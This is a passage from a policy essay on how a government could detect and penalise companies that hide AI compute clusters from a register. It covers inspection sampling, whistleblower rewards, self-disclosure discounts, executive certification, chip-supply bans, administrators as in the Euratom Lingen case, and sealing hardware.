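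The consultants blame the missing reports on late national submissions, technical faults in a new system, and operators that rent space to customers and don't have those customers' data. Most of the missing reports probably had nothing to do with concealment. Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect the reports, and its government faced criticism for this in the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. No EU country could say how many data centres it had in total, which is worrying for anyone planning a complete register of clusters in 120 days.

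Only 77% of the data centres that did report supplied data that the consultants judged reliable on a set of basic checks. Some figures implied that a data centre had run at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year. A register of clusters could reject impossible figures as soon as an operator entered them, and the consultants were preparing a similar check for the EU database.

More Dutch data centres filed in the second round, but many were still missing. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counts 104 reports, 24 more than the year before, which covers between 36% and 57% of Dutch data centres, depending on the estimate of the total. Of the sites that filed, 27% left out their energy use. These had 48% of the reported floor space, so large sites were more likely to omit it. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED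 data* (September 2026) also mentions worries about confidentiality in the second round.

If a register of clusters began with a similar response, a company hiding 120,000 chips would be one of more than a thousand that hadn't filed. The agency would need to send reminders quickly and help honest operators with their forms, partly so that companies that still hadn't filed would look suspicious.

### Random inspections

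Random inspections are the main way to check declared sites for extra chips. If the agency visits 5% of declared sites each quarter, a given site has a 34% chance of at least one visit over the two years in the standing example. At 10% a quarter, the chance is 57%. Because the selection is random, the operator can't predict when a visit will come or make one less likely by appearing trustworthy.

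Inspectors can find undeclared chips by checking a random sample, without counting every chip. If an operator has declared only 80,000 of the 120,000 chips in a building, an inspector who checks the serial numbers of ten randomly chosen chips has a 98% chance of finding at least one that isn't on the list. Smaller omissions require much larger samples. If only 120 of the 120,000 chips are undeclared, the inspector has to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. The sample must be drawn from the whole building, because a sample drawn from the operator's own list can't include an undeclared chip.

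Visits to declared sites won't uncover a cluster somewhere else, so the agency also needs to choose some inspection sites from sources that don't depend on declarations, such as lists of large electricity customers or buildings with unusual cooling equipment. If one of 2,000 such places hides a cluster, 100 random visits have a 5% chance of finding it. Using records and images to narrow the list to 200 raises the chance to 50%.

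Inspecting sites at random also lets the agency estimate how common violations are, whereas inspections based on tips or suspicious records find a biased sample of offenders. If inspectors visit 200 randomly chosen declared sites and find no false declarations, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of declared sites have a false declaration its inspectors would notice. The chemical weapons authorities would need evidence of this kind to tell good compliance from weak detection.

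### Combining several sources

An agency can have a good chance of finding an undeclared cluster by combining several sources, even if each is weak alone. Suppose the agency has a 40% chance of finding the cluster through chip records, 30% through power records and 20% through satellite images. If the sources are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 33.6%, so the agency has about a 66% chance of finding the cluster. Tips from employees could raise that chance further.

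However, the sources may miss the same clusters. Suppose that half of hidden clusters belong to careless owners and half to careful ones. The three sources have 80%, 60% and 40% chances of finding a careless owner's cluster, and no chance of finding a careful owner's. The average chances are still 40%, 30% and 20%, but the agency now finds about 95% of the careless owners' clusters and none of the others, or about 48% overall. In the most extreme case, power records and images expose only clusters that chip records would also have exposed, and the combined chance is 40%.

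An average detection probability can mislead an agency that is setting a fine. If the average is 48%, a fine of about $2.1 billion would seem to offset a $1 billion gain. That fine would deter careless owners, but no fine would deter careful owners who were certain they could not be found. An agency should therefore look for sources of evidence that fail for different reasons. For example, customs data and sales records may both repeat the same false invoice, but an electricity meter reading does not depend on the invoice.

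None of these percentages is a measurement. Koopmanschap and Barten rate whether each method works at each size of site, but they don't calculate probabilities. They also say active concealment needs more research. A government could get better numbers by having one team try to locate data centres whose addresses another team had withheld. This trial would probably overestimate the chance of finding a site whose owner was hiding it.

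### From a suspicion to proof

To impose a penalty, the agency has to prove who controlled the site, how many chips the site held, that the chips formed one cluster, and how long the operator left them undeclared. Satellite images can help establish the dates, and a lease or power contract can help identify the operator. Sales records can show how many chips the company received. Usually, only somebody inside the building can confirm that the chips are there and how they are connected.

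The threshold affects how much of this evidence the agency needs. If a cooling estimate puts an undeclared site at 60,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents, even the lowest figure is 3,750 times the MIRI threshold, so the agency would mainly have to prove that the equipment was AI hardware. Under the American proposal's threshold of about 101,000, the same estimate would leave it unclear whether the operator had to declare the site, and the agency would need an exact count to prove a violation. Under either threshold, it would need an exact count if the fine depended on the number of chips.

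An operator can prevent such a count by refusing to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state's refusal to cooperate can support a presumption that it has broken the rules. They add that an AI agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. A similar presumption in an implementing act would let the agency rely on sales records and cooling estimates unless the operator produced better evidence. Courts would probably accept such a presumption more readily in a civil case than in a criminal one.

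### What the agency would need

The agency would need the power to make chip makers, server vendors and resellers report each sale, and to make electricity companies report large new connections and unusually flat loads. Customs and planning authorities would have to share their records, which may require changes to confidentiality laws. The agency would also need the power to question staff and to enter declared and undeclared premises, with a warrant where the constitution requires one.

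Its staff could be fairly small if the threshold were high. The table gives an invented example for a country with 2,000 declared sites, assuming each employee works 200 eight-hour days a year.

| Task | Workload each year | Time per case | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting 5% of sites each quarter | 400 visits | 15 person-days | 30 |
| Investigating gaps in records | 1,200 gaps | 2 person-days | 12 |
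| Checking leads from satellite images | 5,000 leads | 1 hour | 3 |

At $200,000 per employee, these 45 people would cost $9 million a year, not including images, software and lawyers. For comparison, the American office that oversees companies' compliance with the chemical weapons treaty had a budget of $5.7 million in 2005. Even if the total were several times $9 million, it would be small compared with a $10 billion fine.

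A threshold of 16 chips would require a much larger agency. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 MW, enough power for about 100 H100s, and clusters just above the MIRI threshold need less than a fifth of that. The agency could inspect large sites often and small ones rarely, relying on sellers' reports for most of the latter. It would also need engineers who can read a network diagram and recognise chips that a company designed for itself. Those engineers could earn far more working for the operators, so hiring them might be harder than getting the legal powers.

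## Informants and companies that come forward

Some engineers know where hidden clusters are because they built them or keep them running. A tip from one of them could save an agency months of work with sales records and satellite images. The company may also come forward if the law sets a lower penalty for confessing than for being caught.

### How many people know

Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protections for whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing in their own organisation). They think whistleblower programmes could help where an owner is deliberately hiding a site, but note that smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

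The table shows how the chance of at least one report over two years depends on the number of people who know about a hidden cluster. It assumes that they act independently, and it uses invented figures for the yearly chance that a given person reports the cluster.

| People who know | Each has a 0.1% chance a year | Each has a 0.2% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 8% |
| 200 | 33% | 55% |
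| 1,000 | 86% | 98% |

If the agency's other sources had a 10% chance of finding the cluster and 200 people knew about it, tips at the lower rate would raise the total chance to about 40%. The minimum fine for a $1 billion gain would then fall from $10 billion to about $2.5 billion.

People at a secret site wouldn't really act independently, because the company would pick staff it trusted. Many also wouldn't know anything was wrong. An electrician can see that a hall is full of servers but not whether the legal department has declared them. An implementing act could require operators to post a registration number and the declared chip count inside every site, and let anyone check the registration number with the agency. Hundreds of technicians and contractors could then notice a missing or false declaration. The posted notice would reveal little, since people inside the building already know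 where it is.

A company that used its hidden cluster for forbidden training would also need researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Some researchers might report a secret project because it frightened them.

### Paying for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the best-known American reward programme for informants. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the informant receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person in 2023. *Issue Brief*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. That figure doesn't show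 how many of the cases the SEC would have found without a tip.

The Treasury has a similar programme for money laundering and sanctions violations. Congress added a 10% minimum award in December 2022, but the Treasury had announced no awards by the end of 2024. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's tax agency, has paid informants under a separate law. In 2012, it awarded $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had told the authorities how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. He had just left prison, where he had served time for his own part in the scheme.

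Some evidence suggests that rewards produce useful cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health-care informants can often sue under the False Claims Act, which gives them a share of what the government recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The False Claims Act would rarely help with a hidden cluster, because the operator usually hasn't cheated the government out of money.

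A closer model is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill that would reward tips about export-control violations with 10% to 30% of the fine collected. Foreigners could claim rewards, and informants could stay anonymous until the government needed their names to pay them. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. However, the bill provides only that the department "may" pay an award, so the 10% minimum would apply only if it chose to pay one.

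A percentage of a small fine gives informants little incentive to come forward. The present export-control maximum for eight missed reports is about $3 million, so an informant in the standing example would receive between $300,000 and $900,000. A senior engineer could lose more than that by being fired. With a $10 billion fine, the award would be between $1 billion and $3 billion, which is far more than anybody needs and would be hard to defend in public. An implementing act could cap awards at, say, $100 million.

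A cap would also reduce an informant's incentive to wait. If a $10 billion fine built up evenly over two years, an informant entitled to 10% would gain $1.37 million for each day of delay. The Senate bill discourages waiting by making timeliness a factor in the award and by paying only for information the department doesn't already have, so an informant who waits may lose the reward to a colleague who reports first.

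The Senate passed the reward bill on 20 May 2026, unanimously according to the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, 2025). In late November, lawmakers were trying to attach chip-export measures to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills they were drawing on, and the reward bill isn't one of them. If it doesn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

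### Secrecy agreements and retaliation

Money may matter less to an informant than keeping a job and shares in the company. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue that American law protects AI employees poorly. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and many dangers that worry these employees are still legal.

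An implementing act would partly solve this problem by making it illegal to hide a cluster. But an employee who learned that the company planned to omit a cluster from its next declaration would be reporting something that hadn't happened yet. California's SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone who knew only that a cluster was missing from the register might not qualify for that protection.

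The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety or national security, as well as violations of federal AI law. It would protect whistleblowers from retaliation but would not pay them, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment also covers contractors, who do much of the building of data centres. A draft called the Great American AI Act contained a third set of protections. Its sponsors split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills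 Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The MIRI draft goes further than any of these bills. Article X covers employees, suppliers, officials and their families, who could report undeclared data centres and false declarations, among other things, whether carried out, attempted or planned. States would have to prevent retaliation, treat secrecy agreements as void where they block such reports, and offer informants asylum. The draft leaves cash rewards optional. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues worry that people might see rewards as paying citizens to betray their own countries. That worry seems weaker when a government pays its own citizens for reporting a company that broke domestic law.

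Article X also contains a dangerous conflict. It requires the coalition's technical body to protect informants' identities, but another paragraph requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese cluster, the technical body could therefore give Beijing the report, including the engineer's name. The draft should state that the promise of confidentiality overrides the duty to share.

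### False reports and leaks

Rewards attract bad tips as well as good ones. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. The Senate bill would let the Commerce Department bar people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible, and it would pay only for information given under penalty of perjury. With a register, officials could dismiss many mistaken tips in minutes by checking whether the site was already listed. A tip that a declared site held extra chips would take longer to check, and a company might send one just to get inspectors into a competitor's building.

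Companies will also object that informants could leak trade secrets. An informant only needs to tell the agency where the chips are, who controls them and roughly how many there are. The law could protect disclosure of those facts to the agency without protecting anyone who copies a model's weights or sends the details to a newspaper.

The Senate bill is stricter with people whose job is to look for violations. Compliance and internal audit staff would generally get a reward only if they had first reported the problem inside the company and then waited 120 days. Exceptions apply, such as when the company is obstructing an investigation. The rule gives a company time to fix its mistakes, but if states update a register every 90 days, the register would receive at least one more false declaration during the wait.

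### What a confession should cost

Voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own violation in return for a lower penalty. Kaplow and Shavell set out the economic case for it in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Silence costs the company pF on average, as before, so it will confess if the reduced fine, r, is no more than that:

r ≤ pF

Suppose the fine is $4 billion and the detection probability is 0.25. Staying silent then costs a company $1 billion on average, so the fine for confessing can be at most $1 billion if companies are to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell's main insight is that a discount of this size needn't weaken deterrence. A company deciding whether to hide a cluster still expects hiding it to cost $1 billion, whether it later confesses or stays silent. The state saves the cost of investigating companies that confess, and it also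 gets a more accurate register of clusters.

The reduced fine can't be too low either. If hiding the cluster earned the company G, a fine below G would let it hide the cluster, keep the profit and confess later. The fine for confessing therefore has to satisfy

G ≤ r ≤ pF

If a company gains $1 billion and the full fine is $4 billion, only a reduced fine of exactly $1 billion works. If the full fine were $8 billion, the agency could choose any reduced fine between $1 billion and $2 billion, which is a good reason to set the full fine well above the minimum.

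A company that confesses also gives up whatever it would have gained by continuing to hide its cluster. If it expected to gain another $400 million and faced an average fine of $1 billion for staying hidden, it would confess only if the reduced fine was $600 million or less. Because the company has already gained $1 billion, it would still profit after paying that reduced fine, so the $4 billion fine can't both deter it at the start and bring it forward later.

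### Companies that prefer not to know

A company's leaders often would not know about an undeclared cluster unless they looked for it, perhaps in a foreign subsidiary or a business they had just bought. Jennifer Arlen explained in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) why heavy liability can discourage them from looking. A company's internal checks deter employees from breaking the law, but they also produce evidence of the violations that still happen, which raises the company's expected fine.

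Suppose headquarters thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its divisions has an undeclared cluster. If the fine is $4 billion and the authorities have a 25% chance of finding the cluster, the expected fine is $200 million. An internal audit would create emails and witnesses. If these raised the chance of detection to 75%, the expected fine would rise to $600 million, and a cautious lawyer might advise against the audit.

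A discount for confession changes this calculation. If the audit costs $5 million and is certain to find any hidden cluster, it pays for itself as long as the fine for confessing is below $975 million. The discount has to be slightly larger than Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives, because the company needs a reason to search as well as a reason to confess. The law could also treat the lack of a system for finding undeclared chips as an aggravating factor, so that ignorance is no longer the safe choice.

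### What existing programmes have achieved

The Commerce Department's 50% discount for exporters that report themselves would cut a $4 billion fine to $2 billion, so confessing would make financial sense only if the company put its chance of being caught at 50% or more. If confessing also persuaded officials that the case wasn't egregious, the maximum base penalty could fall from twice the transaction value to half of it. That 75% reduction would bring the $4 billion fine down to $1 billion, which equals the expected fine for staying silent if the chance of being caught is 25%. But the company couldn't be sure in advance of getting the larger reduction.

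In September 2024, the department made self-disclosure easier. Companies can now send a short description of minor or technical violations and combine several in one quarterly filing. For a significant violation, they send an initial notice and then have 180 days to submit a full account. That would be too long for a register of clusters, so a company should have to give the location and approximate number of chips in its first notice. It can find out both within days.

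Most of the evidence on whether such discounts work comes from the Audit Policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 days can avoid the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence. The EPA can still take any money the company saved by breaking the rules, so the policy is close to setting r equal to G.

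In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found itself. The companies had mostly disclosed minor offences, such as reporting and record-keeping failures. Operators might similarly confess to mistyped serial numbers and stay silent about whole clusters. An agency shouldn't treat many small confessions as a sign of honesty, or reward them with fewer inspections.

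In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Kaplow and Shavell's formula predicts the first result, because a recent inspection raises a company's estimate of the probability that it will be caught. Penalty discounts for companies that come forward therefore can't replace inspections.

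### An amnesty for the first register

When a register opens, some operators will already have something to hide. A company that had bought smuggled chips, for instance, would expose itself to an export-control penalty by declaring them truthfully. An amnesty for companies that declare in the first 90 of the MIRI draft's 120 days would leave the government a month to check the declarations.

For most operators, an amnesty for companies that come forward would only need to cover late or corrected filings. Extending it to smuggled chips is harder to justify because it lets smugglers keep what they bought, but it still seems worthwhile, since an undeclared cluster can do more harm than an unpunished purchase. The amnesty shouldn't cover forbidden training, and it should cover only chips that a company acquired before the government announced it, because otherwise smugglers would rush to buy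 more.

The IRS's treatment of hidden foreign accounts is an encouraging example. In 2009, UBS paid $780 million to settle charges of helping Americans evade tax, and agreed to hand over details of more than 4,000 accounts. The IRS offered reduced penalties to people who came forward, and by the time it closed the programme in 2018, about 56,000 had done so and paid $11.1 billion in taxes, interest and penalties. Many must have feared that their own bank would be next. An agency could create similar fear by collecting chip makers' sales records before an amnesty began and telling operators it had them.

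The IRS reopened its offer several times, which could have encouraged people to wait. It limited that risk by raising the main penalty from 20% of the highest account balance in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. The number of people coming forward fell from about 18,000 in 2011 to 600 in 2017. An operator that expects a second free amnesty has little reason to use the first. If the fine were $4 billion and half of a 25% detection risk came before the second amnesty, hiding until then would cost $500 million on average, so a company that had already gained $1 billion would keep an average of half of it.

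After the amnesty, the reduced fine for companies that come forward should rise with every missed declaration. In the running example, the company gains about $125 million a quarter, so adding that amount for each missed declaration would remove the profit from delay. The fine would reach $1 billion after two years. The agency would need to err on the high side when estimating the gain, and the same corporate group should be able to get the discount only once every few years.

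Like the right to correct a mistake, the discount must end before the company knows it is about to be caught. If the company in the standing example could always confess at the last moment, it would pay $1 billion only in the 25% of cases where somebody was about to find the cluster. Its average fine would be $250 million, and hiding would be profitable again. The full discount should therefore end as soon as the agency receives a credible tip or opens an inquiry, whether or not the company knows. An operator that suspects one of its engineers is about to report it would then have a reason to confess first.

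A race to report first could be unfair to an employee who warned the company before going to the agency. If the company used the warning to confess first, the employee might receive nothing under the Senate bill's definition of original information. The SEC avoids a similar problem by treating a tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report, if the employee contacts the SEC within 120 days. An implementing act could do the same with a shorter deadline and pay the employee a share of the reduced fine.

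## Penalties other than fines on the company

Some operators won't confess, and the threat of a fine won't deter them. A subsidiary with no assets can't pay one, and a state-owned operator would pay with public money. A company may also believe that being first to build a very powerful AI is worth more than any fine a court could impose.

One answer to a company that values its lead above money is to take away the lead. The reasoning behind the minimum fine, F ≥ G/p, also works in months. Suppose that hiding a cluster puts a company L months further ahead of its rivals, and that the state can set it back by T months if it is caught, for instance by denying it new chips. Hiding stops being worthwhile when

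T ≥ L/p

If a hidden cluster gains the company three months and the probability of detection is 0.25, the penalty has to set the company back a year to deter it. At a probability of 0.1, the setback has to last two and a half years, which might leave the company unable to compete seriously. Even this won't deter a company that expects to win outright before anyone finds the cluster.

### Making an officer sign

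After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign every quarterly and annual report and certify that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

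An implementing act could require the chief executive to certify that each declaration lists every cluster the group owns or rents. This would change the incentives of an executive who holds 0.1% of the shares and expects to gain as much from hiding a cluster as the fine would cost, because a bonus would be hard to weigh against a 10% chance of prison. Certification would also give prosecutors a named person to question. Without it, they might find that several managers each thought someone else had filed the declaration.

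Prosecutors would still have to prove what that person knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to fraud, and some testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

A milder penalty can work without such proof. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, Sarbanes-Oxley lets the Securities and Exchange Commission recover bonuses and share-sale profits that the company's chief executive and chief financial officer received in the year after the false filing. In 2011, Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the agency had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. A similar rule for clusters would give executives a reason to look for undeclared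 chips.

The evidence that certification made company reports more truthful is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys found in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008) that after 2002 companies manipulated their accounting estimates less, but more often flattered their profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The improvement can't all be credited to certification, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a new regulator for auditors, and the accounting scandals that preceded it had frightened companies. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors hardly reacted to an earlier order that made the heads of the largest companies swear to their accounts in the summer of 2002. Investors may already have known which companies' accounts to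 trust.

Operators might respond as the companies in the first study did, by changing the underlying facts so that they have less to certify. For example, a chief executive could move some clusters to a separate company, rent them back, and truthfully certify only the rest. The certificate should therefore cover rented chips.

The usual objection to personal liability is that it frightens honest officers. Nobody running a group with hundreds of sites can count the chips personally, so a careful officer might refuse to sign a declaration that a reckless one would sign. The law can meet most of this objection by limiting prison to officers who know the declaration is false and by accepting qualified certificates. For example, an officer could certify that the declaration is complete except for one foreign site that staff could not check, and the agency would then know where to send inspectors.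 Site managers could also sign for their own buildings, as many companies arranged internally after 2002. The fear seems exaggerated, because listed American companies have found officers willing to sign every quarter since then.

### Cutting off chips

A company that wants to stay ahead in AI needs new chips more than cash. The closest legal model for cutting off its chip supply is the denial order. The US Commerce Department uses these orders to bar a company from taking part in exports covered by US rules and to bar others from supplying it with such exports.

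The department used a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2017, ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran. It accepted penalties of $1.19 billion and a seven-year denial order, which the department suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. ZTE told the department that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid many of them full bonuses. In April 2018, the department activated the order because of these false statements. ZTE depended on American components, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

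This is about as strong as a corporate penalty gets, and it was imposed for lying to a regulator, which a fine of more than a billion dollars hadn't prevented. But the order lasted only three months. President Trump complained that it was eliminating too many jobs in China, and in June the department agreed to lift it in exchange for another $1 billion, $400 million in escrow, a new board and an outside compliance team for ten years.

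A government would find it harder still to ruin one of its own companies, especially one whose models its army uses. A ban limited to new AI chips would be easier to keep in place. The company in the standing example could keep running and repairing its declared clusters and serving its customers while its rivals bought newer hardware. The legislature could also make the ban start automatically once the agency proves deliberate concealment, so that a minister who wanted to spare the company would have to lift the ban publicly and give reasons.

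An implementing act would need its own version of the denial order. A denial order covers exports, so it could stop an American operator from equipping a data centre abroad but not from buying chips for one in Texas. The new order would have to bind chip makers, resellers and companies that rent out computing power, because an operator barred only from buying chips would rent computing power instead.

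### Exclusion from public contracts

American agencies can bar a company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. The bar applies across the government, but an agency can make an exception if it has a compelling reason. The official purpose of the bar is to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish them.

The cost of exclusion from government contracts depends on how much profit the company makes from them, so an AI laboratory with no government customers would lose nothing. Suppose the company in the running example gets 2% of its turnover from the government and keeps a fifth of that as profit. Three years of exclusion would cost it $4.8 billion, which is enough to offset a $1 billion gain if the probability of detection is at least 21%.

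Agencies also tend to leave themselves ways to keep buying from a company they have barred. In November 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency barred BP from new federal contracts after the company agreed to plead guilty to crimes connected with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP, a large supplier of fuel to the American armed forces, kept supplying them under its existing contracts. The agency lifted the bar in March 2014.

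Public contracts can also help the government collect a fine. Under the American chemical weapons act, the government may deduct a civil penalty from any money it owes the offender. A company with $8 billion a year in government business would have trouble refusing to pay. Barring it from contracts would gradually remove that source of money, so it makes sense to collect the fine first.

### Court orders to declare

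The same act lets the government ask a federal court to restrain violations and to "compel the taking of any action" that the act or the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The power to compel action is broader than the act's penalties because it doesn't mention wilfulness, so a court could probably order a company to declare a plant that it had forgotten. The government can also serve the court papers on a defendant outside the United States, which would help against a foreign operator that does business in the country.

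An order places little burden on a company that obeys it, so it deters nobody from hiding a cluster. Its value lies in the penalties for disobeying it. A company that ignores a court order is in contempt, and the judge can impose a fine that grows until the company complies, or detain the officers responsible. In 2008, the US government asked a secret surveillance court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if it kept refusing to hand over users' data, and Yahoo complied. Under the same formula, the daily fine on the company in the standing example would exceed its $1.4 million daily gain in the fourth week, and the total would reach $7.2 billion after 12 weeks.

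Once the agency has found one hidden cluster, it could ask a court to order the company to count the chips at every site it controls and file the results under oath by a fixed date. This order would cover sites the agency has never heard of, which it couldn't ask the court to have declared individually. If the company left out a second cluster, it would be violating the court order as well as the reporting law.

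### The administrators at Lingen

When a company's records can't be trusted, an outsider can take charge of them, as has happened under the treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear energy community. Article 83 of the treaty gives the European Commission four sanctions against companies that break the rules on safeguarding nuclear material, none of which is a fine. From least to most severe, they are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

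In 1990, the Commission used the third against Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in Germany. The plant had about 200 employees and, since 1979, had received more than 350 consignments of uranium from its parent company in Richland, in the United States. It had returned the empty containers without a mistake.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes how the mistake happened. On 8 May, workers removed one of four boxes of uranium from a pallet, left the pallet outside near the empty containers and forgot about it. Three days later, another employee was loading 72 empty containers for Richland. He noticed the pallet's radioactive material labels, but assumed from its position that its containers were empty and replaced the labels with ones marking them as empty. About 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium left on an ordinary lorry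 and was flown from Luxembourg to Seattle. A routine radiation check in Richland detected it on 15 May, and the company told the Commission the next day. The seals showed that nobody had taken any of the uranium.

The Commission accepted that the export was unintentional. The annual stocktake had differed from the books by only about 0.1%. But the company had exported nuclear material without giving notice and had failed to record the change in its stock. The Commission blamed a series of careless acts that no second check had caught, and it considered the breach too serious for a warning. On 1 August, less than three months after the shipment, it placed the company under administration for four months, limited to safeguards matters.

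The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 August 1990* (1990) appointed three men as administrators, with Germany's agreement, to serve from 21 August to 21 December. Their task was to correct the plant's internal rules on nuclear material and make sure people followed them. They could enter any office, read any document and give any instruction to managers or staff.

The company challenged the sanction on 6 October. Under the treaty, a challenge suspends the sanction unless the Court of Justice orders otherwise, so the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The Court's *Order of the Court* (1990) records the company's arguments that it had decided to mark emptied boxes and check every load of empty containers for radiation, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. However, the company didn't object to the administrators finishing their term. The Court pointed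 out that nobody at the plant had noticed the uranium was missing until somebody else reported it, and it ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, when only two weeks of the term remained. A less cooperative company could have used its challenge to keep the administrators out for months.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) also addressed the arguments that the Commission could punish only an ongoing breach and that the sanction was disproportionate. The Court dismissed the company's case more than two years after the administrators had left.

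An administrator would suit an operator whose chip records are unreliable. The administrator could check purchase files against the chips in the racks, correct the next declaration and leave a working inventory system in place. Customers would notice nothing, and the sanction works even on a subsidiary with no money. An implementing act should let the administration continue during a challenge unless a court stops it. Four months would be short for a group with hundreds of sites. The administrator would also see a great deal of information that competitors would pay for, so the law would need strict rules on the administrator's later employment.

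Later Euratom cases brought lighter penalties. In 1992 the European Commission gave a warning to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's site at Dounreay, in Scotland, for failing to keep proper records of the quantities and location of its material. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) gave another to the operator of Sellafield, in England. The nearest parallel to an undeclared cluster is the case of a Portuguese nuclear research centre that didn't send a correct and complete description of its installation on time and had no reliable inventory. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021) gave the centre a warning and three months to report what it had fixed.

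All three warnings went to public bodies or state-owned companies, while the private company that reported its own mistake within a day was placed under administrators. The Lingen uranium had crossed an ocean unnoticed, which may explain the difference. Still, an operator deciding whether to report a violation would learn from these cases that doing so might not lead to a milder sanction. Agencies should treat self-disclosure as a mitigating factor when they choose the type of sanction, as well as when they set a fine.

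### Powering down and sealing hardware

Euratom's most severe sanction is to take away the nuclear material. The equivalent for a cluster is an order to switch off the undeclared chips, followed if necessary by confiscation.

An order to switch off a cluster is a weak deterrent on its own. In the standing example, the operator would lose $5.76 million in rental value each day. For the loss to reach the $10 billion needed for deterrence when the chance of detection is one in ten, the cluster would have to stay off for nearly five years, by which time the chips would be worth little. The order is more useful for stopping any forbidden training at once. Confiscation costs the operator more and works even against a subsidiary that owns nothing but the chips, but it can penalize an innocent leasing company that believed the cluster was registered.

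Inspectors could seal the circuit breakers and the main network switches instead of all 15,000 servers, and watch the electricity meter from outside. The law must also punish anyone who breaks a seal, whatever the reason. In 2006, European Commission inspectors investigating the German energy company E.ON sealed a room in Munich overnight and found the seal damaged in the morning. E.ON blamed a cleaning product, among other things. The Commission fined it €38 million without having to prove that anybody had removed a document.

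The strongest argument against a shutdown is that it could harm customers, such as a hospital or a bank, who may not know that the cluster's owner never declared it. But a hidden cluster can do its worst damage in a few hours, so the agency can't wait months for every customer to find another supplier. The agency could start by cutting the fast links between servers. The chips could then no longer work together on a large training run, but a single eight-chip server could still answer customers' questions with many existing models. The operator could have 30 days, with inspectors on site, to move its customers to declared clusters before the power was cut. If it had no spare capacity, it would have to pay a competitor to take them.

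### Choosing where to start

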